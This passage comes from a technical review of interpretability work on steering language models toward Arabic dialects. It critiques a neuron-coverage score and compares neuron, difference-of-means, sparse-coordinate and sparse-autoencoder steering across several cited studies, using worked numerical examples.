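Fanar's measured values fall between the two estimates, as expected if both middle and late layers contribute to the aggregate. ALLaM's values are higher than both estimates. This may be partly because layer 30 has a long dialect direction and more selected neurons than the other late layers. The output vectors may also be far from random. If the neurons in a layer tend to write along the same few dimensions in which the dialect direction is large, even neurons unrelated to dialect will cover more than k/d. Random sets of real neurons share this tendency, so they are a better baseline than the formula.

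The formula does explain why longer lists have higher coverage. Within each model, random coverage is roughly proportional to list length, at 9 to 11 percentage points per 1,000 neurons in ALLaM and about 1.5 in Fanar. Comparing dialects by raw coverage therefore partly compares their list lengths. Elozeiri and colleagues note that Riyadh is consistently among the weakest cases and relate this to the poor steering results for Gulf dialects. But Riyadh also has the shortest list in both models, and in ALLaM its lift of 1.95 points is higher than Doha's or Rabat's.

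### Contributions from earlier layers

Elozeiri and colleagues state that the score measures the overlap of subspaces, not how strongly the neurons fire. They do not discuss a more serious mismatch in what the formula compares. The residual stream is a running total, so the dialect direction at layer 30 includes everything that attention and neurons added in earlier layers, but the span at layer 30 includes only that layer's neurons.

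As a result, coverage can be low even when a single neuron produces the whole dialect direction. In a hypothetical 32-layer model, one neuron in the tenth layer adds (1, 0, 0) on Egyptian text and nothing on MSA text, and no later layer changes the result. The dialect direction is then (1, 0, 0) from the tenth layer to the last. Coverage is 100% in the tenth layer and 0% in the 22 layers after it, which have no dialect neurons. The aggregate coverage is 1/23, or 4.3%, which is lower than that of any of the twelve neuron lists in ALLaM and Fanar.

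A fairer measure would include only what each feed-forward block adds. Researchers could record each block's output on matched Egyptian and MSA sentences, take the average difference, and use the selected neurons' actual activations to calculate how much of it comes from them. In the imaginary model, this method would correctly attribute the entire difference to the neuron in the tenth layer.

The formula can also misstate coverage in Fanar, whose architecture, described in *Gemma 2*, normalizes the output of each feed-forward block before adding it to the residual stream. This step, RMSNorm, divides the output by a measure of its size and then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned factor. The division leaves the span unchanged, but the learned factors can change it. With factors of 1 and 3, for example, a neuron whose output vector is (1, 1) adds a multiple of (1, 3) to the stream.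 If the dialect direction is also (1, 3), the true coverage is 100%, but the formula gives 80% if it ignores the factors.

The published formula uses the output vectors without this step. Unless the code includes it, Fanar's coverage figures are for slightly different subspaces than intended. The random sets would have the same error, so it would affect the comparison with chance less than the raw values.

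The normalization also limits neuron steering. It divides by the overall size of the block's output, so amplifying a few neurons shrinks the contribution of all the others and cannot make the total grow without limit. This could be one reason Fanar needed a higher amplification factor than ALLaM.

### What rescaling can reach

Elozeiri and colleagues describe the span as the part of the residual stream that the selected neurons can reach. It contains every combination of their output vectors, with positive or negative weights. Neuron steering is far more restricted because it multiplies all of a dialect's neurons by the same factor. For a given token, it can only push the stream further in the direction of the sum those neurons were already adding.

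Amplifying neurons with high coverage may not push the model towards the dialect at all. If the dialect direction is again (3, 4, 0), and one neuron writes along the first axis and another along the second, coverage is 100%. On some token their activations could be 4 and −3, which is possible in models where the activation is a product of two numbers. Doubling both would then add (4, −3, 0), which is at right angles to the dialect direction. Adding (3, 4, 0) instead would require multiplying the first activation by 1.75 and the second by about −0.33.

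In another respect, the span understates what the neurons can do. Amplifying a neuron in layer 29 changes the input to layers 30 and 31, so it can change what attention and other neurons add there, including along directions outside the original span. Elozeiri and colleagues say that low coverage means the dialect direction has components that rescaling the neurons cannot reach, but this is true only of what the neurons add directly at their own layer.

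### Overlap and causal effect

Coverage weights all parts of the dialect direction equally, although only some of them may affect the text. Covering 10% of the direction could therefore be plenty if the neurons' span contains those parts, and even 50% could be useless without them.

Elozeiri and colleagues nevertheless call the limited coverage "causally consequential" and say it explains the gap between the two steering methods. None of their experiments varied coverage while keeping everything else the same, so the claim rests on low coverage and weak neuron steering occurring together.

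If coverage explained the steering results, lists with more lift should steer better. This holds in Fanar, where Cairo, Rabat, Beirut and Doha rank in that order for both lift and the change in ADI2 when researchers amplify the neurons. It does not hold in ALLaM. Amplifying its Rabat neurons, which have almost no lift, nearly doubled the ADI2 score for Moroccan and produced the only increase in the judge's average among the eight combinations of model and dialect. Amplifying its Beirut neurons, which have the second-highest lift, lowered the ADI2 score for Syrian. With four dialects per model, both patterns are at most suggestive.

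It is also hard to say what would count as high coverage. The obvious comparison is with a pair of separate languages, where neuron steering can work well. If the French neurons in a multilingual model covered 60% of the difference between French and English, 20% for Cairo would look low. But low coverage could not be the reason that dialects are harder to steer if the French neurons covered only 15%. Elozeiri and colleagues don't report coverage for languages, although their central question is whether dialects can be steered like languages.

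A direct causal test would split the dialect direction into the part inside the neurons' span and the part outside it. Researchers would scale the two parts to the same length, add each to the residual stream in separate runs, and compare the resulting text. The direction's projection onto the span of a random set of neurons would serve as a control. The late layers of ALLaM would suit this test because they contain most of the selected neurons and adding the full direction there also raised ADI2. If the part inside the span produced Egyptian text and the random projection did not, the selected neurons would matter more than their coverage suggests. If only the part outside the span worked, the dialect would depend mainly on something those neurons do not write to the residual stream.

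## Sparse features and sparse residual dimensions

Besides using a few neurons or one dense direction, a model could encode a language variety in a few coordinates of the residual stream, regardless of which neurons write to them. It could also use a few of the directions that a sparse autoencoder finds, each of which spans many coordinates but acts as a single unit. Researchers have tested both ideas on whole languages.

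Whether a code looks sparse depends on the axes used to describe it. In the earlier invented example, the dialect direction was (2, 2, 2, 2), which is nonzero in all four coordinates. If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along this direction, the same vector becomes (4, 0, 0, 0).

### A few coordinates of the residual stream

*Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* (2025) argues that a language occupies only a few coordinates of the residual stream. This is unexpected because the stream's axes are arbitrary in principle. The researchers first observed that in Llama2-13B, most coordinates changed little between layer 22 and the final layer, 40, but a small group changed a lot. Over the same layers, the words that the activations most resembled changed from English to the target language. They suspected that the small group of coordinates controls this switch.

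One version of the method takes 50 English sentences and their translations, averages the final-layer activations for each language, and keeps the 400 coordinates where the averages differ most. This is the difference of means with most of its coordinates discarded. The other version needs only 50 sentences in the target language and compares their average activations at an intermediate layer with those at the final layer.

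To steer the model, the researchers overwrite the selected coordinates at one layer and leave the rest alone:

new hᵢ = αμᵢ for each selected coordinate i

Here μ is the target language's average activation at the final layer, and α is a scaling factor, set to 0.4 for Llama2-7B. The test prompts are requests to translate from English that don't name the target language. The table shows averages over French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. BLEU is computed only on answers in the target language, so the last column shows BLEU multiplied by the share of answers in that language.

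| Model | What the researchers changed | Right language | BLEU | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | LAPE neurons | 72.3% | 21.8 | 15.8 |
| Llama2-7B | Coordinates, from target-language text | 91.1% | 18.3 | 16.6 |
| Llama2-7B | Coordinates, from parallel text | 92.6% | 17.9 | 16.6 |
| Llama2-13B | LAPE neurons | 63.7% | 22.4 | 14.2 |
| Llama2-13B | Coordinates, from target-language text | 96.9% | 16.7 | 16.1 |
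| Llama2-13B | Coordinates, from parallel text | 96.3% | 18.1 | 17.4 |

Overwriting coordinates produced the right language more often than intervening on neurons, but the neuron interventions gave better translations when they worked. In Llama2-7B, the neuron interventions had the higher product for French, Spanish and Chinese. They scored lower overall because they did worse in German and produced Japanese only 20.5% of the time, compared with 76.5% for overwriting coordinates.

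The results for smaller sets of coordinates are stronger evidence of sparsity than the result for 400. Llama2-7B has 4,096 coordinates, and if the values of a random direction follow a normal distribution, the largest 400 hold about 43% of its squared length. The largest 50 would hold only about 10%, yet overwriting 50 gave a product of 13.6, compared with 15.8 for 400 in the same test. As a control, overwriting 50 random coordinates would show whether the choice of coordinates matters.

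The method is also sensitive to its settings. In Llama-3.1-8B, the product was 19.5 with coordinates from target-language text but only 7.7 with coordinates from parallel text. The researchers suspect the settings for the second case, carried over from Llama2-7B, were unsuitable. In Aya23-8B, a multilingual model, neither version produced Chinese more than 23% of the time.

Related languages share many of the selected coordinates. Chinese and Japanese share 193 of 400, and French and Spanish share 152, while two random sets would share about 39. Arabic dialects would probably share even more, so the version that uses only target-language text seems a poor fit for them. It would find coordinates that change between layers on Egyptian sentences, but many of these might change in the same way for MSA. Comparing matched Egyptian and MSA sentences would avoid this problem.

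### Features that respond to one language

A sparse autoencoder describes the residual stream with a new and much larger set of units. It is a small network that researchers train on a language model's activations at one layer. It turns each activation vector x into a long list of feature activations f, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b_dec

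ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training fixes the weights W_enc, the constants b_enc and b_dec, and the directions d₁, d₂ and so on, so each feature has a fixed direction in the residual stream and an activation that varies with the text, much like a neuron. But training also rewards the autoencoder for using few features at a time. The autoencoder could represent the dialect direction (2, 2, 2, 2) as a single feature with the direction (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and an activation of 4, even if four neurons produce it in the model.

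Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features that respond to one language. They used existing autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 100 matched sentences in each of ten languages, including Arabic. Their score for a feature and a language is simple:

score = average activation in that language − average activation in the other languages

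For most languages, one feature scored far above the rest. Unlike LAPE, the score accounts for how strongly a feature responds, but it still undervalues features shared by several varieties. For Egyptian, a feature with an activation of 6 in all six Arabic dialects and 0 in MSA scores 6 − 30/6 = 1, while a feature with an activation of 6 in Egyptian alone scores 6.

The features respond to context as well as to individual words. Deng and colleagues took sentences that ended in a noun and replaced the noun with its equivalent in another language. After a Spanish opening, the Spanish feature was more active on a French or Korean noun than when the noun stood alone, and the feature for the noun's own language was less active. The Spanish feature rose more on French nouns than on Korean ones. Egyptian and MSA share many words, so a feature for Egyptian would be more useful if it stayed active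 on those words in an Egyptian sentence.

To test whether the model uses these features, the researchers removed the part of the residual stream that lies along a feature's direction:

x′ = x − (x · d̂)d̂

Here d̂ is the direction scaled to length 1. Removing a feature this way is a stronger operation than switching it off, because it also removes whatever other features contribute along the same direction. Removing a language's top two features made the model much worse at predicting text in that language and had much less effect on other languages. In some layers, removing two French features together worsened prediction of French text by more than the sum of their separate effects.

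Removing one language's features sometimes affected another language. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two Spanish features. Removing the French features harmed Spanish considerably in some layers but had almost no effect on Japanese in any layer. Dialects are closer to one another than French is to Spanish, so they may share more features, and removing one dialect's features could also harm related dialects.

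Deng and colleagues also combined features with ordinary steering vectors by adding a difference-of-means vector only at tokens where the top two features of the language they were steering away from were active. Compared with adding the vector at every token, this raised the success rate in 21 of 27 combinations of model and language, and in 25 it did less damage to text in other languages. The feature-based version acted on three layers and the ordinary version on one, because ordinary steering worked less well with more layers. The features only select the tokens, and the dense direction still does the steering. An Arabic version could steer only at tokens where MSA features are active.

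### Steering with a handful of features

Wong, Sajjad and Siddique (2026), in *LangFIR*, steered the model with the features themselves, and found them without any text in other languages. Many features that are active in every French sentence respond to something other than French, such as punctuation or spaces. To filter these out, they also ran the model on sequences of random tokens, and kept a feature if it was active in all 100 sentences of the target language but not in all 100 random sequences. In Llama-3.1-8B, this usually left fewer than five features for each language.

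Removing the top two of these features at a layer raised the model's prediction loss substantially for the target language and hardly at all for others. But removing the English features had almost no effect. Wong and colleagues suggest that information about English is mixed with general concepts and spread over many features. If so, MSA might be encoded the same way in a model trained mostly on MSA, which would make it hard to suppress by removing a few features.

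For steering, they added up the directions of the strongest features, each weighted by its average activation in the target language, and scaled the sum to a fixed strength. They tested this in twelve languages, with the same kind of translation prompt as *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions*. The figures below are again the share of answers in the right language multiplied by BLEU.

| Model | Prompt names the language | Difference of means | Difference over all features | A few selected features | Selected coordinates |
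|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.2 | 15.3 | 14.7 | 15.5 | 9.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 35.5 | 23.9 | 23.2 | 26.6 | 13.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.7 | 22.2 | 4.7 | 23.4 | 7.6 |

A few features did about as well as the full difference of means, or slightly better. In Llama-3.1-8B, even one feature worked well, and 10 sentences were enough to find the features. Skipping the random-token step cut the share of answers in the right language by a factor of about 18. The coordinates did much worse, but Wong and colleagues changed the original method slightly by adding them as a vector instead of overwriting them.

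Naming the language in the prompt worked better for translation than any kind of steering. It failed on a second task, in which the model had to read an English passage and answer questions about it in another language. The model nearly always answered in English. The average score for overlap with the correct answer was 10.8 with the prompt, 18.9 with the difference of means and 19.4 with the selected features.

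These results show how a code can be both sparse and distributed. It involves few features, but adding them amounts to adding a single vector that may have components in every coordinate, and thousands of neurons may normally contribute to that vector.

Researchers could look for something similar in dialects by using the coverage score to measure how much of the Egyptian direction lies in the span of a few features. Coverage by chance would be a much smaller problem than it was for neurons, because three random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions cover less than 0.1% of any given direction on average.

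### Neurons and directions on 32 languages

*CLaS-Bench* (Gurgurov, Al Ghussin et al., 2026) compared neurons, directions and sparse autoencoders on distinct languages. The benchmark has 70 questions, such as "Can you explain the basics of quantum computing?", in 32 languages. Native speakers corrected the machine translations. For each target language, the model receives the questions in all 32 languages, 2,240 in total, and should answer them all in the target language.

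A classifier checks the language of each answer, and another language model, Qwen-3-8B, rates whether it is relevant and coherent. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two results, which is low if either is low. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, adding the difference of means for Arabic produced Arabic 97.1% of the time with a relevance of 81.8%, for a score of 88.8.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Aya-Expanse-8B |
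|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 84.5 | 83.1 |
| LAPE neurons | 80.1 | 84.2 |
| Instruction in English | 67.7 | 90.2 |
| Instruction in the target language | 67.3 | 88.9 |
| Linear probe | 48.6 | 15.0 |
| Difference over all autoencoder features | 42.3 | – |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 23.6 | 11.1 |
| Principal components | 15.1 | 7.1 |

A model unaffected by steering that always answered in the language of the question would score about 6, because one question in 32 is already in the target language. Principal components were therefore nearly useless for steering Aya. The probe and linear discriminant analysis find directions that best separate the target language from others, but those directions steered much worse than the difference of means, which shows that a direction that is good for decoding a variety can be poor for controlling it.

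According to the abstract, the difference of means "consistently outperforms" all the other methods, but this holds only for the Llama averages. It beat the neurons in 23 of 32 languages in Llama but in only seven in Aya, with one tie in each model. Directions therefore do not reliably beat neurons when the varieties are distinct languages. The simple instructions did better than both in Aya but often failed in Llama. When asked to answer in English, Llama did so only 3.7% of the time, barely more than if it had ignored the instruction.

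The results for closely related languages are the most relevant to dialects. This table gives the share of answers in the right language.

| Target language | Llama: neurons | Llama: difference of means | Aya: neurons | Aya: difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 38.2% | 92.8% | 99.7% | 68.8% |
| Norwegian | 56.9% | 90.3% | 85.1% | 70.0% |
| Slovak | 57.8% | 77.9% | 98.5% | 60.5% |

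Llama's results resemble the Arabic ones, since the neurons did poorly at producing a language with close relatives. The answers meant to be in Danish were otherwise fine, with a relevance of 90.1%, so many may have been in Norwegian or Swedish. But in Aya, the difference of means did poorly, while the neurons almost always produced Danish.

Shared neurons cannot fully explain Llama's failures. The benchmark's counts imply a Jaccard overlap between the Danish and Norwegian neuron lists of 0.75 in Llama and 0.81 in Aya, both higher than the averages for Arabic dialects in ALLaM and Fanar. Yet Aya reliably produced Danish when Gurgurov and colleagues steered its neurons, so neuron steering can work despite high overlap.

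This success may be partly due to how they changed the neurons. As in *Language Arithmetics*, they used stored average activations for the target language, and silencing the neurons for other languages again helped. Elozeiri and colleagues instead multiplied the current activations, so Aya's results are another reason to try stored averages on the Arabic dialect neurons.

The sparse autoencoder's low score is probably weak evidence about sparse features, because Gurgurov and colleagues used all the features instead of selecting a few language features. They computed the difference between two languages over all features and converted it back into the residual stream, which is close to using an ordinary difference of means, plus any errors from the autoencoder. Wong and colleagues found that a similar method scored only 4.7 in Llama-3.1-8B, while a few selected features scored 23.4. Autoencoders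 were also available for only five of the model's layers. The score may also understate what the method can do, because the benchmark's text reports the best results at a strength of 15, but its table of final settings lists 5.

### Choosing neurons by their effect on the output

The poor results for dialect neurons could come from choosing the neurons by how often they fire. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, chose neurons by their effect on the model's output and found that these neurons describe a computation about as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

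Their main test was English subject-verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is", and after "The parent" it should do the reverse. The researchers measured the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs and estimated how much each neuron contributed to it:

attribution = (activation on one sentence − activation on the other) × effect of a small change in activation on the output

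The second factor comes from the gradient, which is how fast the output changes with the neuron's activation. They calculated the gradient in a simplified version of the model that treats nonlinear steps as linear, then tested the chosen neurons in the original model.

Two invented neurons show how this differs from LAPE. The output here is the model's preference for an Egyptian word over its MSA equivalent.

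| Neuron | Activation on MSA | Activation on Egyptian | Effect per unit | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Q | 5 | 7 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

LAPE would select P, which fires only on Egyptian, and exclude Q, which fires on both. But P barely affects the choice of word, and Q contributes 30 times as much. If many dialect neurons are like Q, the Arabic experiments may have amplified the wrong ones.

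To check their selection, Arora and colleagues kept the chosen neurons as they were and fixed all the others at their average activations. They then measured how much of the original preference remained:

faithfulness = (preference with chosen neurons − preference with none) / (preference of full model − preference with none)

If the full model's preference is 5 and fixing every neuron lowers it to 1, then chosen neurons that give 4.8 on their own have a faithfulness of (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 95%. About 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness on held-out sentences. Fixing those 200 and leaving the rest alone removed nearly all of the preference, so no large group of other neurons could replace them.

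The researchers needed about 100 times as many units when they used the coordinates of the feed-forward blocks' outputs instead of neurons. This fits the idea that the neurons form a privileged basis.

Multiplication can work well on neurons chosen this way. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activation of one neuron by values from 0 to 2 on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", and in most cases this changed the top answer from the capital to the state. However, the neuron was already involved in answering, so the experiment does not show that multiplication could make a model produce dialect from an MSA prompt.

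Choosing a verb form is also much simpler than writing in a dialect, which requires many choices of words and grammar. A few hundred neurons might control the choice between the Egyptian and MSA words for "won't", and a different few hundred might control the choice between the words for "afterwards". Each choice would then involve relatively few neurons, but the dialect as a whole would depend on many. Researchers could test this by computing attributions for many pairs of words in matched sentences and counting how often the same neurons recur across pairs.

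Neurons selected by their effect may not be specific to one variety. Le and Li selected Vietnamese neurons in a similar way, and silencing them also harmed the model's English and Chinese. A neuron that helps a model write any kind of Arabic could contribute to an Egyptian word without favouring it over the MSA one. Measuring the difference between the neuron's contributions to the two words, as Arora and colleagues did for verbs, should remove much of this shared effect.

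### From languages to dialects

None of these studies tests dialects within one language, so it is unclear whether their results apply to dialects. A model might have a feature for Egyptian Arabic, or it might combine features for Arabic, informal speech and particular Egyptian words. The random-token method would probably not distinguish these cases. It would keep features for Arabic in general when applied to Egyptian sentences, because random tokens seldom form Arabic text.

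Replacing the random tokens with MSA sentences would remove the general Arabic features. The requirement that a feature be active in every sentence would also have to be relaxed, because the MADAR sentences are short and some contain nothing distinctively Egyptian. Comparing with matched Moroccan sentences would again help separate Egyptian from casual Arabic.

Fanar would be convenient for a first attempt because it is based on Gemma-2-9B, for which sparse autoencoders already exist. Researchers would have to check that these still reconstruct Fanar's activations accurately after its further training on Arabic. Even then, failing to find an Egyptian feature would not prove that the model lacks one. Deng and colleagues point out that the developers did not train the autoencoders on curated multilingual text, and an autoencoder that saw little Egyptian Arabic would be unlikely to learn a feature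 for it.
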